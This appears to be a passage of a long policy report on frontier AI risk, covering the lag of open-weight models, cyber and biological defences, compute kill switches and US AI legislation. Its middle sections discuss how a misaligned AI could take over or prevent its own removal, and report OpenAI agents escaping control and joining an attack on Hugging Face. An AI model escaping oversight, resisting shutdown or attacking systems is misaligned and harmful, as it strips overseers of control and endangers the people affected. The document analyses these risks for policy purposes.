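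Bernardi and colleagues offer a scheme for deciding what to do with the time. They take it as given that a capability exists and has spread, and look for later points at which someone could still prevent damage. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, a government can act at three points:

- **Avoid the harmful use.** Countries agree to track and prosecute such attackers, and get better at spotting intruders before they strike.
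- **Defend against the initial harm.** Grid operators use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, and warn one another about attacks.
- **Remedy the damage.** Hospitals have backup power, engineers practise restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

If each of the three sets of measures halved the expected damage, an eighth of it would remain. The work is also continuous, because new capabilities keep arriving and someone has to check whether earlier measures worked. Bernardi and colleagues admit that societies can be very slow to adapt. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

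Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that superintelligence will arrive suddenly, give similar advice for a different reason. They think a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email might be marketing or fraud, for example, so they would put the main defences in email filters and browsers, where attacks reach their targets. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation.

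AI as Normal Technology predicts that slow-moving hospitals, utilities and government offices will delay AI's spread, but its advice depends on these same organisations strengthening their defences. Criminal gangs have no procurement rules to slow them down, so they could adopt AI faster. One reader of the newsletter of the same name replied that some limits on access might be needed quite soon as a stopgap, and that some of the periods for adapting could be very challenging.

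### How long is the buffer?

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, and that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The four-month figure is a rough estimate. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says that standard tests run models in a simpler setup than the coding tools their developers trained them to use.

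The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier at hacking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on a different set of tests, so it is not clear that the gap is still closing.

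Whether a few months are enough depends on the defence. The table subtracts the buffer from the time each defence takes. The last column assumes that researchers also foresaw the capability six months before any model had it and that defenders started work at once.

| Defence | Time needed | Left exposed with a 4-month buffer | With a 7-month buffer | With 7 months plus 6 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
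| Fixing a browser that updates itself | 2 months | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Replacing vulnerable hospital equipment | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months | Not at all |
| Getting a vaccine authorised, at the speed of Covid-19 | 11 months | 7 months | 4 months | Not at all |
| Vaccinating half the world, at the speed of Covid-19 | 24 months | 20 months | 17 months | 11 months |

The browser and hospital times are assumptions. The other two are based on the Covid-19 pandemic. British regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and about half the world's population was fully vaccinated by the end of 2021.

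Hospitals can be slow to install security fixes. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which had not installed the fix. A four-month buffer would have been about twice as long, but it would have helped only if someone had used it to get the fix installed.

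Buffers can also overlap. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every three months, and each becomes widely available after four months but takes a year to defend against. Each then leaves people exposed for eight months, so at any time attackers have two or three capabilities that defenders aren't ready for. Toner says she doesn't like humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

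The buffer can end before an open-weight model catches up. Bernardi and colleagues point out that users find ways around a closed model's safeguards, and that thieves may copy the model itself.

### Cyberattack: fixes are cheap to copy

Once a programmer has written a fix, millions of computers can install it at almost no cost. Defenders can also search their own code before an attacker with an equally good model can. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, according to Anthropic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025.

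Anthropic then gave Mozilla access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it had not released to the public. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms. Mozilla used to think it could only make attacks expensive, but it claims in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

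The length of the head start matters a great deal. Suppose a new model could find 400 flaws in a program, and the program's maker fixes 30 per cent of the remaining ones each month. After four months 96 are left, and after seven months 33. That is real progress, but an attacker may need only one flaw, and the next model will find flaws that this one missed.

Both leading American companies now give defenders early or special access, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that organisations must register to use either company's most capable hacking models. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, tried a temporary version of this in August, when it delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*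 (2026). A two-week delay adds about an eighth to a four-month buffer.

Attackers can also work backwards from a fix to the flaw it repairs. Firefox is open-source, so a fix can appear in its public code before users receive the update. Working backwards from a fix used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 18 recent Firefox fixes into 8 working attacks without human help, and 21 fixes to the core of Windows into 8 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* quotes the company's conclusion that one person could now do this with a month's worth of fixes in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars.

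That study used closed models, but in October Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could do something similar. It turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For this kind of attack the buffer has already run out, and people's protection depends on how soon they get the update.

A whole network is harder to attack than a single program. AISI's main test of network attacks uses a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking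 even when it was released.

These results are reassuring only for mid-2026. AISI says that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded, and that its measurements can't predict whether open models will match them. Mythos Preview dates from April, so at Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent would have been due in October or November. The simulated network also had no staff or software actively defending it, which makes it easier to attack than a well-defended real one.

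Attackers can afford many failed attempts. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $1,000 would buy 11, 21 or 840 attempts respectively. Hundreds of attempts help if the model succeeds once in a few hundred tries, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

Z.ai's figures make the gap look smaller than the government tests do. The company says GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Z.ai had trained the model on finding vulnerabilities, and the Anthropic and OpenAI models still scored higher on a test of building attacks. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A range of tests by outsiders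 is stronger evidence than a company's best score on one test, although a criminal may need only the skill that one test measures.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, believes frontier models can find and repair most of the flaws in time, and that the hard part is getting the repairs installed.

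Delangue's argument fits Firefox, which updates itself on hundreds of millions of computers, while Papadatos's fits old equipment that operators are afraid to switch off. So far, early access has been most useful to organisations that already had good security engineers. Toner's first suggestion for the buffer, a large programme to train and support the operators of critical infrastructure, is aimed at organisations without them, and it needs more people and money than providing model access does.

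### Biological attack: one pathogen against many possible defences

Vaccines take far longer to reach people than software updates. Companies have to test them in people, make billions of doses and find staff to give the injections, and some people will refuse. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, and if it is contagious it spreads by itself.

The warning is also less useful than in computing. Mozilla can run a new model to see which flaws it finds in Firefox, but health officials who learn that a model can help a novice make a pathogen still don't know which pathogen to expect. They can prepare for known threats, as the United States does by keeping enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. But nobody can start work on a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet, so for a new virus the eleven months in the table would begin after the attack. The Coalition for Epidemic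 Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that time to 100 days, which still leaves out most of the manufacturing and distribution.

Most of the preparations that can be made within a buffer work against many diseases. Toner, who says she is no expert in biology, suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Suppose each person infected with a new virus would infect three others. If cleaner indoor air halves that number, and 60 per cent of people cut the infections they pass on by 70 per cent by wearing masks and staying at home, it falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.58, or 0.87. The outbreak then shrinks, because each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If the virus were twice as contagious, the same measures would leave the number at 1.74,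 and the outbreak would keep growing, though more slowly than without them.

Attackers, too, face physical obstacles. They have to order some of their materials, so Toner recommends that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening matters more once models run on private machines because, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out, nobody can then detect misuse by monitoring what users ask, or enforce a refusal. Attackers also need laboratory skills, because a model can describe the bench work but not do it for them.

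*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one randomised trial of how much AI models help with that skill. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. Half could use the internet and AI models, and the other half only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole process, against five of the 76 without it, so there was no sign that AI helped anyone finish.

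The AI group did better, however, on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people.

Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also tested novices over one summer, whereas trained biologists might use a model to solve a harder problem, and a determined group could work for longer. Above all, it tested models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026. By the end of January 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 had matched o3, one of OpenAI's best models when the trial began, on Epoch AI's index. A trial that takes most of a year from first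 experiment to publication therefore produces its results only after the buffer has run out.

The result is evidence against the claim that chatbots had already made biological weapons easy by 2025. That year, Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had begun, partly because OpenAI had described its models as close to giving novices meaningful help. The trial suggests that the buffer had not yet ended for complete beginners. That is a reason to build defences quickly, since biological threats need the longest preparation and come with the least certain warning.

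### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants to always favour defence rather than wait for a particular warning. His November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* argues that the profit motive alone will not lead to the right technologies, so people have to choose them. He calls this programme d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without giving a central authority more power.

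Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains why he wants all of these together. If attack is easier than defence, people will eventually accept anyone who offers protection, and may never get rid of them. Under strong central control, the centre can itself be the source of the danger. Slowing technology down gives up large benefits and rewards whoever cheats. His examples of what to build include cheap air monitors, vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions, and software mathematically proven to work as intended.

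Much of this is hard to sell because people can benefit without paying, as when a neighbour's filter cleans the air they breathe. Buterin therefore wants new ways to fund such projects. He would also make the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give companies that run data centres a strong incentive to secure their equipment, but a hospital that can't afford new equipment might just face a lawsuit as well as the damage.

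The way companies currently protect software doesn't fit his principles well. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets their best defensive tools, so everyone else's security depends on their judgement. Publishing the tools would remove that dependence, but attackers would get them on the same day as defenders. In cyber defence, decentralisation therefore conflicts with defence, at least for a few months after each new model.

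Critics of Buterin's first essay argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work too. Buterin found this criticism especially compelling. He would try liability first. If he became convinced it wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work in a "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

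One version would put a small trusted chip in every piece of industrial AI hardware, leaving out consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received three signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for all machines or none, so a government could not exempt its own army.

Such a switch has to exist years before anyone needs it. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute triples every year and only new hardware has the chip. The switch could then cut AI compute by 90 per cent after about two years at the earliest, and by 99 per cent after a little over four, because older machines would still make up the rest. It would also turn off most of the AI that defenders were using, so a year of emergency preparation would have to rely on people and small models.

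Buterin calls the switch a stopgap, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The delay may be even shorter, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier models within a year. Buterin's position is closer to Carlsmith's than the word "acceleration" suggests. Both want governments to have a brake ready, though Buterin hopes they never use it.

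### A misaligned superintelligence

The main objection to resilience is that it prepares society for human attackers. A terrorist with a good model still has limited money, time and skill. A misaligned superintelligence might find attacks that no defender had imagined, run millions of copies of itself and wait until it was sure to win. Societies usually adapt after something has gone wrong, as they did with smog and road deaths, but people might not survive the first attack by a superintelligence.

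Toner largely concedes this, writing that her argument is not about AI takeover and that she is much less hopeful about adapting to machines smarter than people. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their scheme to loss of control. They suggest that governments could restrict automation in high-stakes decisions, require human approval for those decisions, and remove AI systems that decide badly. These measures suit a gradual handover, in which officials can still see what is happening and act, but the remedy fails if a system can prevent its own removal.

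Buterin replies by asking how an AI would take over. It might hack computers, release a plague or persuade people to trust it and distrust one another, and each method has a matching defence. Persuasion is the hardest to block, since training an AI to manipulate someone seems easier than training one to protect them. His list may be incomplete, but most takeover plans would need at least one of these three methods.

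How well the defences hold depends on how far ahead the hostile system is. Suppose it controls 1 per cent of the world's AI chips, and people use the other 99 per cent to run weaker systems that they trust. If it gets ten times as much out of each chip, the defenders are still about ten times as strong. At a hundred times, the sides are about equal, and at a thousand times, the hostile system is about ten times as strong. Real conflicts are less simple, and an attacker can concentrate on one weak point, but the example shows why the dispute is largely about the speed of AI progress. If progress is steady, the latest trusted models are never far behind the newest system. 80,000 Hours' interview with Buterin discusses the opposite case, in which whoever makes one sudden leap quickly finds all the other improvements and takes over everything.

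The AI systems trusted with defence also have to be trustworthy. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack, so a defence that runs on copies of one model could fail all at once. It would be safer to use several independently built models, along with defences that don't use AI, such as air filters and backup generators.

However, a dangerous AI will probably not start out all-powerful. OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026 through ordinary mistakes and previously unknown flaws in common software. Mozilla has been removing hundreds of flaws of this kind. Secure data centres would make it harder for a system like that to escape, copy itself or gather more chips, and people would learn of the danger from a failed attempt while they could still act. Better security can't be relied on to contain a superintelligence, but it might stop a weaker predecessor.

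The case for resilience is therefore strong against criminals and terrorists, reasonable against the first misaligned agents, and weak against a superintelligence that appears suddenly. Someone who fears a sudden superintelligence can't use resilience as a reason to let development run at full speed. Toner's defences take time to build, and each month that developers or governments delay frontier AI gives hospitals another month to replace equipment and factories another month to make masks.

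## What should governments prepare?

Governments would have to pay for most of these defences and enforce most limits on developers. Among the people who oppose a halt, Amodei has offered governments the most detailed programme. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* covers safety rules, jobs, medicine and civil liberties as well as the alliance of democracies. He has a large financial interest in the result because the rules would govern his company, Anthropic, and its competitors. Parts of the programme, such as keeping chips from Chinese developers, would help Anthropic, but the company would also have to pay some of the taxes he suggests. Anthropic also promised substantial money to back its plans for testing and jobs.

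Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report accidents. Amodei says nobody knew enough then to write stricter rules well. After Claude Mythos Preview showed how good models were at hacking, he thought it was time for binding rules.

### Testing models and blocking releases

Amodei would regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft:

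1. A developer trains a model with more compute than a set threshold.
2. A qualified outsider tests it for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
3. The government decides from the results whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the government can block the release or reverse it.
4. The developer promptly reports any safety incident in the four areas.

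Developers would also have to protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and regularly pay experts to try to break in. The tester in the second step could be a government agency or a private firm that the government licenses and inspects. Several competing firms might develop better tests than one agency, but they might also compete by being lenient.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind it covers only companies that develop very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.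 The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

That is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, so the manufacturer has to show that it is safe. Under the draft, a company could release a model unless the government showed that it was dangerous. Suppose testers thought there was a 5 per cent chance that a model would help someone kill more than 50 people within a year. The FAA wouldn't certify an aircraft with that level of risk, but to stop the model's release, government lawyers would have to persuade a judge that a 5 per cent chance counts as a foreseeable, near-term risk.

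Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. For instance, the bill would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending one. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

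The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition prevents developers from paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. A similar conflict of interest arose in aviation when the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A government could reduce the conflict for AI evaluators by collecting the fees and choosing the evaluator itself.

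By 30 November Amodei was asking for more than the October draft contained. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he now wants risk assessments to cover training and internal use as well as release. Such assessments would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed all the new rules. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, whereas the draft would have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

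### Jobs and incomes

Amodei expects AI to bring fast growth, but thinks it may also put many people out of work permanently. He wants governments to start by collecting better statistics, since they have employment data that companies lack, and then to slow the loss of jobs.

Wage insurance pays people who have to take a lower-paid job. In the version Amodei describes, someone who lost a $60,000 job and took one at $40,000 would receive the full difference of $20,000 a year. An American programme for people aged 50 or over who had lost work to foreign competition paid only half the difference, up to $10,000 in total, so the same person would have used up the benefit in a year. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

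Retention incentives are tax breaks for employers who keep their staff. They are inefficient because governments also pay for jobs that were never at risk. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees plans to dismiss 100, and a tax break of $5,000 for each remaining job persuades it to dismiss only 50. The government pays for 950 jobs to save 50, or $95,000 for each job saved. Amodei acknowledges this inefficiency but expects productivity gains to offset the cost.

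Neither measure helps much if AI permanently reduces the demand for human work, because wage insurance only pays people who find a new job and retention incentives only delay dismissals. For that case, he suggests long-term income support, such as a universal basic income, paid for by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments of their own.

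Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, around 60 per cent of what the federal government collected in 2025. About a third of federal revenue comes from payroll taxes, which would shrink just as more people needed support. Amodei argues that rapid growth would enlarge the tax base, but the government would benefit only if it could tax profits and capital gains effectively. Those taxes would be easier to enact before the companies that owe them become much richer and more influential.

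He doesn't think money can replace the purpose and independence people get from work. He thinks policy can mainly give society time to find other sources of both.

### Faster medicine

A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. Amodei expects AI to produce many more candidates and worries that regulators will be overwhelmed. If an agency receives 100 applications a year and can review only 50, it will have a backlog of 150 after three years, and the next applicant will wait three years for a review.

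Drug testing may get somewhat faster without any reform, because a trial needs fewer patients if the drug works better. Doubling the size of the effect cuts the number needed to about a quarter. To save more time, Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some experiments. A model might predict whether a drug is poisonous, which would replace some animal tests, or estimate how patients would have fared without the drug, so that researchers could recruit fewer people for comparison.

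He also wants more use of surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. He considers them especially important for ageing and brain diseases, where the real outcome can take many years to appear. The risk is that a drug can improve the surrogate without helping patients. In 2021 American regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because it removed protein deposits from the brain, although most of their outside advisers doubted that it helped patients. The manufacturer abandoned it three years later.

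These reforms matter for the argument about lives lost by waiting, because a cure saves nobody while it awaits approval. A government that wanted to slow frontier AI could still speed up the approval of drugs that existing models help to find.

### Weapons and surveillance

Most of Amodei's rules restrain companies, but he also wants to restrain the state. To prevent armies of drones that obey illegal orders, he would require courts, legislatures and senior officers to oversee autonomous weapons and the systems that direct them. A court or a legal review panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the system to recognise and obey legitimate oversight.

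Both designs have drawbacks. An enemy who captured the switch could disarm the country. A machine trained to recognise legitimate authority would have to determine who holds it during a constitutional crisis, when people disagree about who that is. Amodei accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, but wants to ban their use at home, including by the police.

He would also stop American agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies. Agencies did this before AI, but AI makes it possible to read all of the data. Finally, he suggests that anyone facing government legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them. This would be of limited use to someone who can't pay a lawyer to act on the AI's advice.

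### What others want from the state

Aschenbrenner expects the government to run AGI development itself. Under his plan, the leading American researchers would move to a secure site and build superintelligence under a government chain of command. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would leave development to companies but have the government track advanced chips, much as it tracks nuclear material. They also want more chip factories in the United States, because a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply. Toner and Bernardi's group would spend public money on defences against cyberattack and disease. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

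| Task for the state | Agreement | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Amodei, Aschenbrenner, and Hendrycks and his co-authors all want it | Toner expects it to gain only time, since other developers will reach the same capability |
| Keeping advanced chips from rivals | The same people want it | Hendrycks and his co-authors also rely on each side being able to disable the other's project, which Aschenbrenner's security would prevent |
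| Running frontier development | Amodei and OpenAI want companies to do it under national rules | Aschenbrenner expects a single government-led project |
| Judging whether a model is safe | Amodei wants outside testers, and Karnofsky wanted laws to follow voluntary tests | A government project would be judging its own models |
| Spending public money | Nearly everyone wants some | Toner would put it into hospitals and disease monitoring, Amodei into incomes, Aschenbrenner into security and infrastructure |

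The sharpest disagreement is over whether companies or a government should build AGI. Amodei thinks AI will become too powerful to entrust fully to either, so he wants each to check the other. A government project would remove that check, but it could also end the race between American companies, which leaves them less time for safety work.

Protecting model weights has the widest support. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing them, and suggests that Congress make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. Such a law would make a pause conditional on a company's security, which inspectors can check, and even people who think misalignment is unlikely have reason to support it.

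American policy on chips has been less consistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said it stopped H200 shipments to China. In November 2026 the department issued a temporary rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through data centres in other countries. House leaders of both parties support adding stricter controls to the annual defence bill.

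### The rules that already exist

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Main requirement | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | An independent audit every year | No |
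| European Union's AI Act | European Commission able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers of the largest models assess and reduce serious risks | Yes, within the EU |
| White House Accord | Companies' first deadlines fall on 31 December | Internal controls and outside auditors, all voluntary | No |
| US-China hotline | Agreed in September 2026 | The two governments tell each other about AI incidents | No |

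In the legal summary *United States*, Tam adds that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reports and whistleblower protection. Federal proposals for audits, tests before release and emergency shutdowns have not become law.

Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass the California, New York and Illinois laws. These laws give officials information, but a company that reported a serious danger could still release its model. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or up to $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But the European rules apply mainly to models that a company offers in the EU, so they largely wouldn't cover a model that an American developer used only internally.

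Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary promises, which the president called "self-policing". The promises include controls to stop models from hacking or gaining access to other systems, an internal team to check that those controls work, and an independent auditor.

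The promises became more specific on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and an independent committee of each company's board is supposed to review whether the company has kept its promises. The deadlines make it easier to see when a company breaks a promise, but there is no penalty for breaking one.

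In June, President Trump also set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

The hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in November, is also a modest measure, because it only helps governments that already know about an incident. Officials could have read about the July attack in the news before OpenAI's own monitoring noticed it.

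### Three bills

By December, Congress had three serious proposals that went further (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee tests, and the government could block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
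| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | The model meets federal safety standards | The government approves it first | No binding federal standards |

The MONITOR Act is closest to how the FAA treats aircraft, because a developer would need a licence before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act covers more of a model's life, since evaluators would test the model before the company used it internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause others, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

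None of the three would override stricter state laws. An earlier draft from June, by Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the new version by early December.

### Preparing for automated AI research

Governments can't decide whether to slow automated AI research if they don't know how much of it is happening. Zvi writes that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants developers to report how much of their AI development they have automated. The revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits of this automation.

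A single percentage would make a poor report. If AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast:

| Share automated | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The first 80 percentage points of automation make research five times as fast, and the next 19 make it twenty times faster again. A government that waited for a high figure before acting could have very little time left. The real acceleration would be smaller, because experiments still need chips and take time to run. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is also the share of work that Claude "leads" under supervision, not the share it does alone. For their reports to be useful, companies would therefore have to state what work people still do and how long it takes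 them, and file every month or so rather than once a year.

Officials also need the power to act on what they read. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government's testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast a developer's models improved or the resources that went into them, and could require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and his colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt a model.

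An emergency order needs practical preparation as well. Officials would have to know which data centres were running the model, whom to call at each one at night, and how to shut the model down without cutting off the hospitals and banks that used it. They could rehearse this with the companies, as engineers rehearse restarting a power grid. This preparation would be cheap compared with the other proposals and wouldn't slow AI development.

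According to Scientific American, Anthropic loosely modelled the coordinated slowdown it suggested in June on the agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The 1987 treaty is an encouraging precedent for inspections because Soviet and American officers watched each other's missiles being destroyed. But the officers were counting large objects, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

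Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the same article, doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down. Anthropic has since delayed its next model, which partly addresses his doubt.

Amodei's programme contains little on this point. In June he wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments should lay the foundations for a stronger response. His list didn't include a way to check that a developer or country had stopped, although he took up verification in September. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, he has a strong reason to ask governments to start building the means of verification now. If he wouldn't, those means would still help enforce the slower pace he already wants.

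### Too early, or too late

Lawmakers who regulate a new technology early may aim at the wrong danger. Amodei makes this objection himself, drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. He warns that unimportant requirements can take up 95 per cent of the effort while the biggest risks are left out. A company can correct its policy in a few weeks, but Congress may take years to correct a law. For this reason, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

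He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to write rules about. The July attack supports his view of the danger, but it also shows how rules can go wrong, because most safety policies had called for checks for that danger only at release. Congress could avoid writing such details into law by telling an agency what to prevent and letting it update the tests. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach further than Anthropic's draft, but it also gives officials more discretion, which they could misuse.

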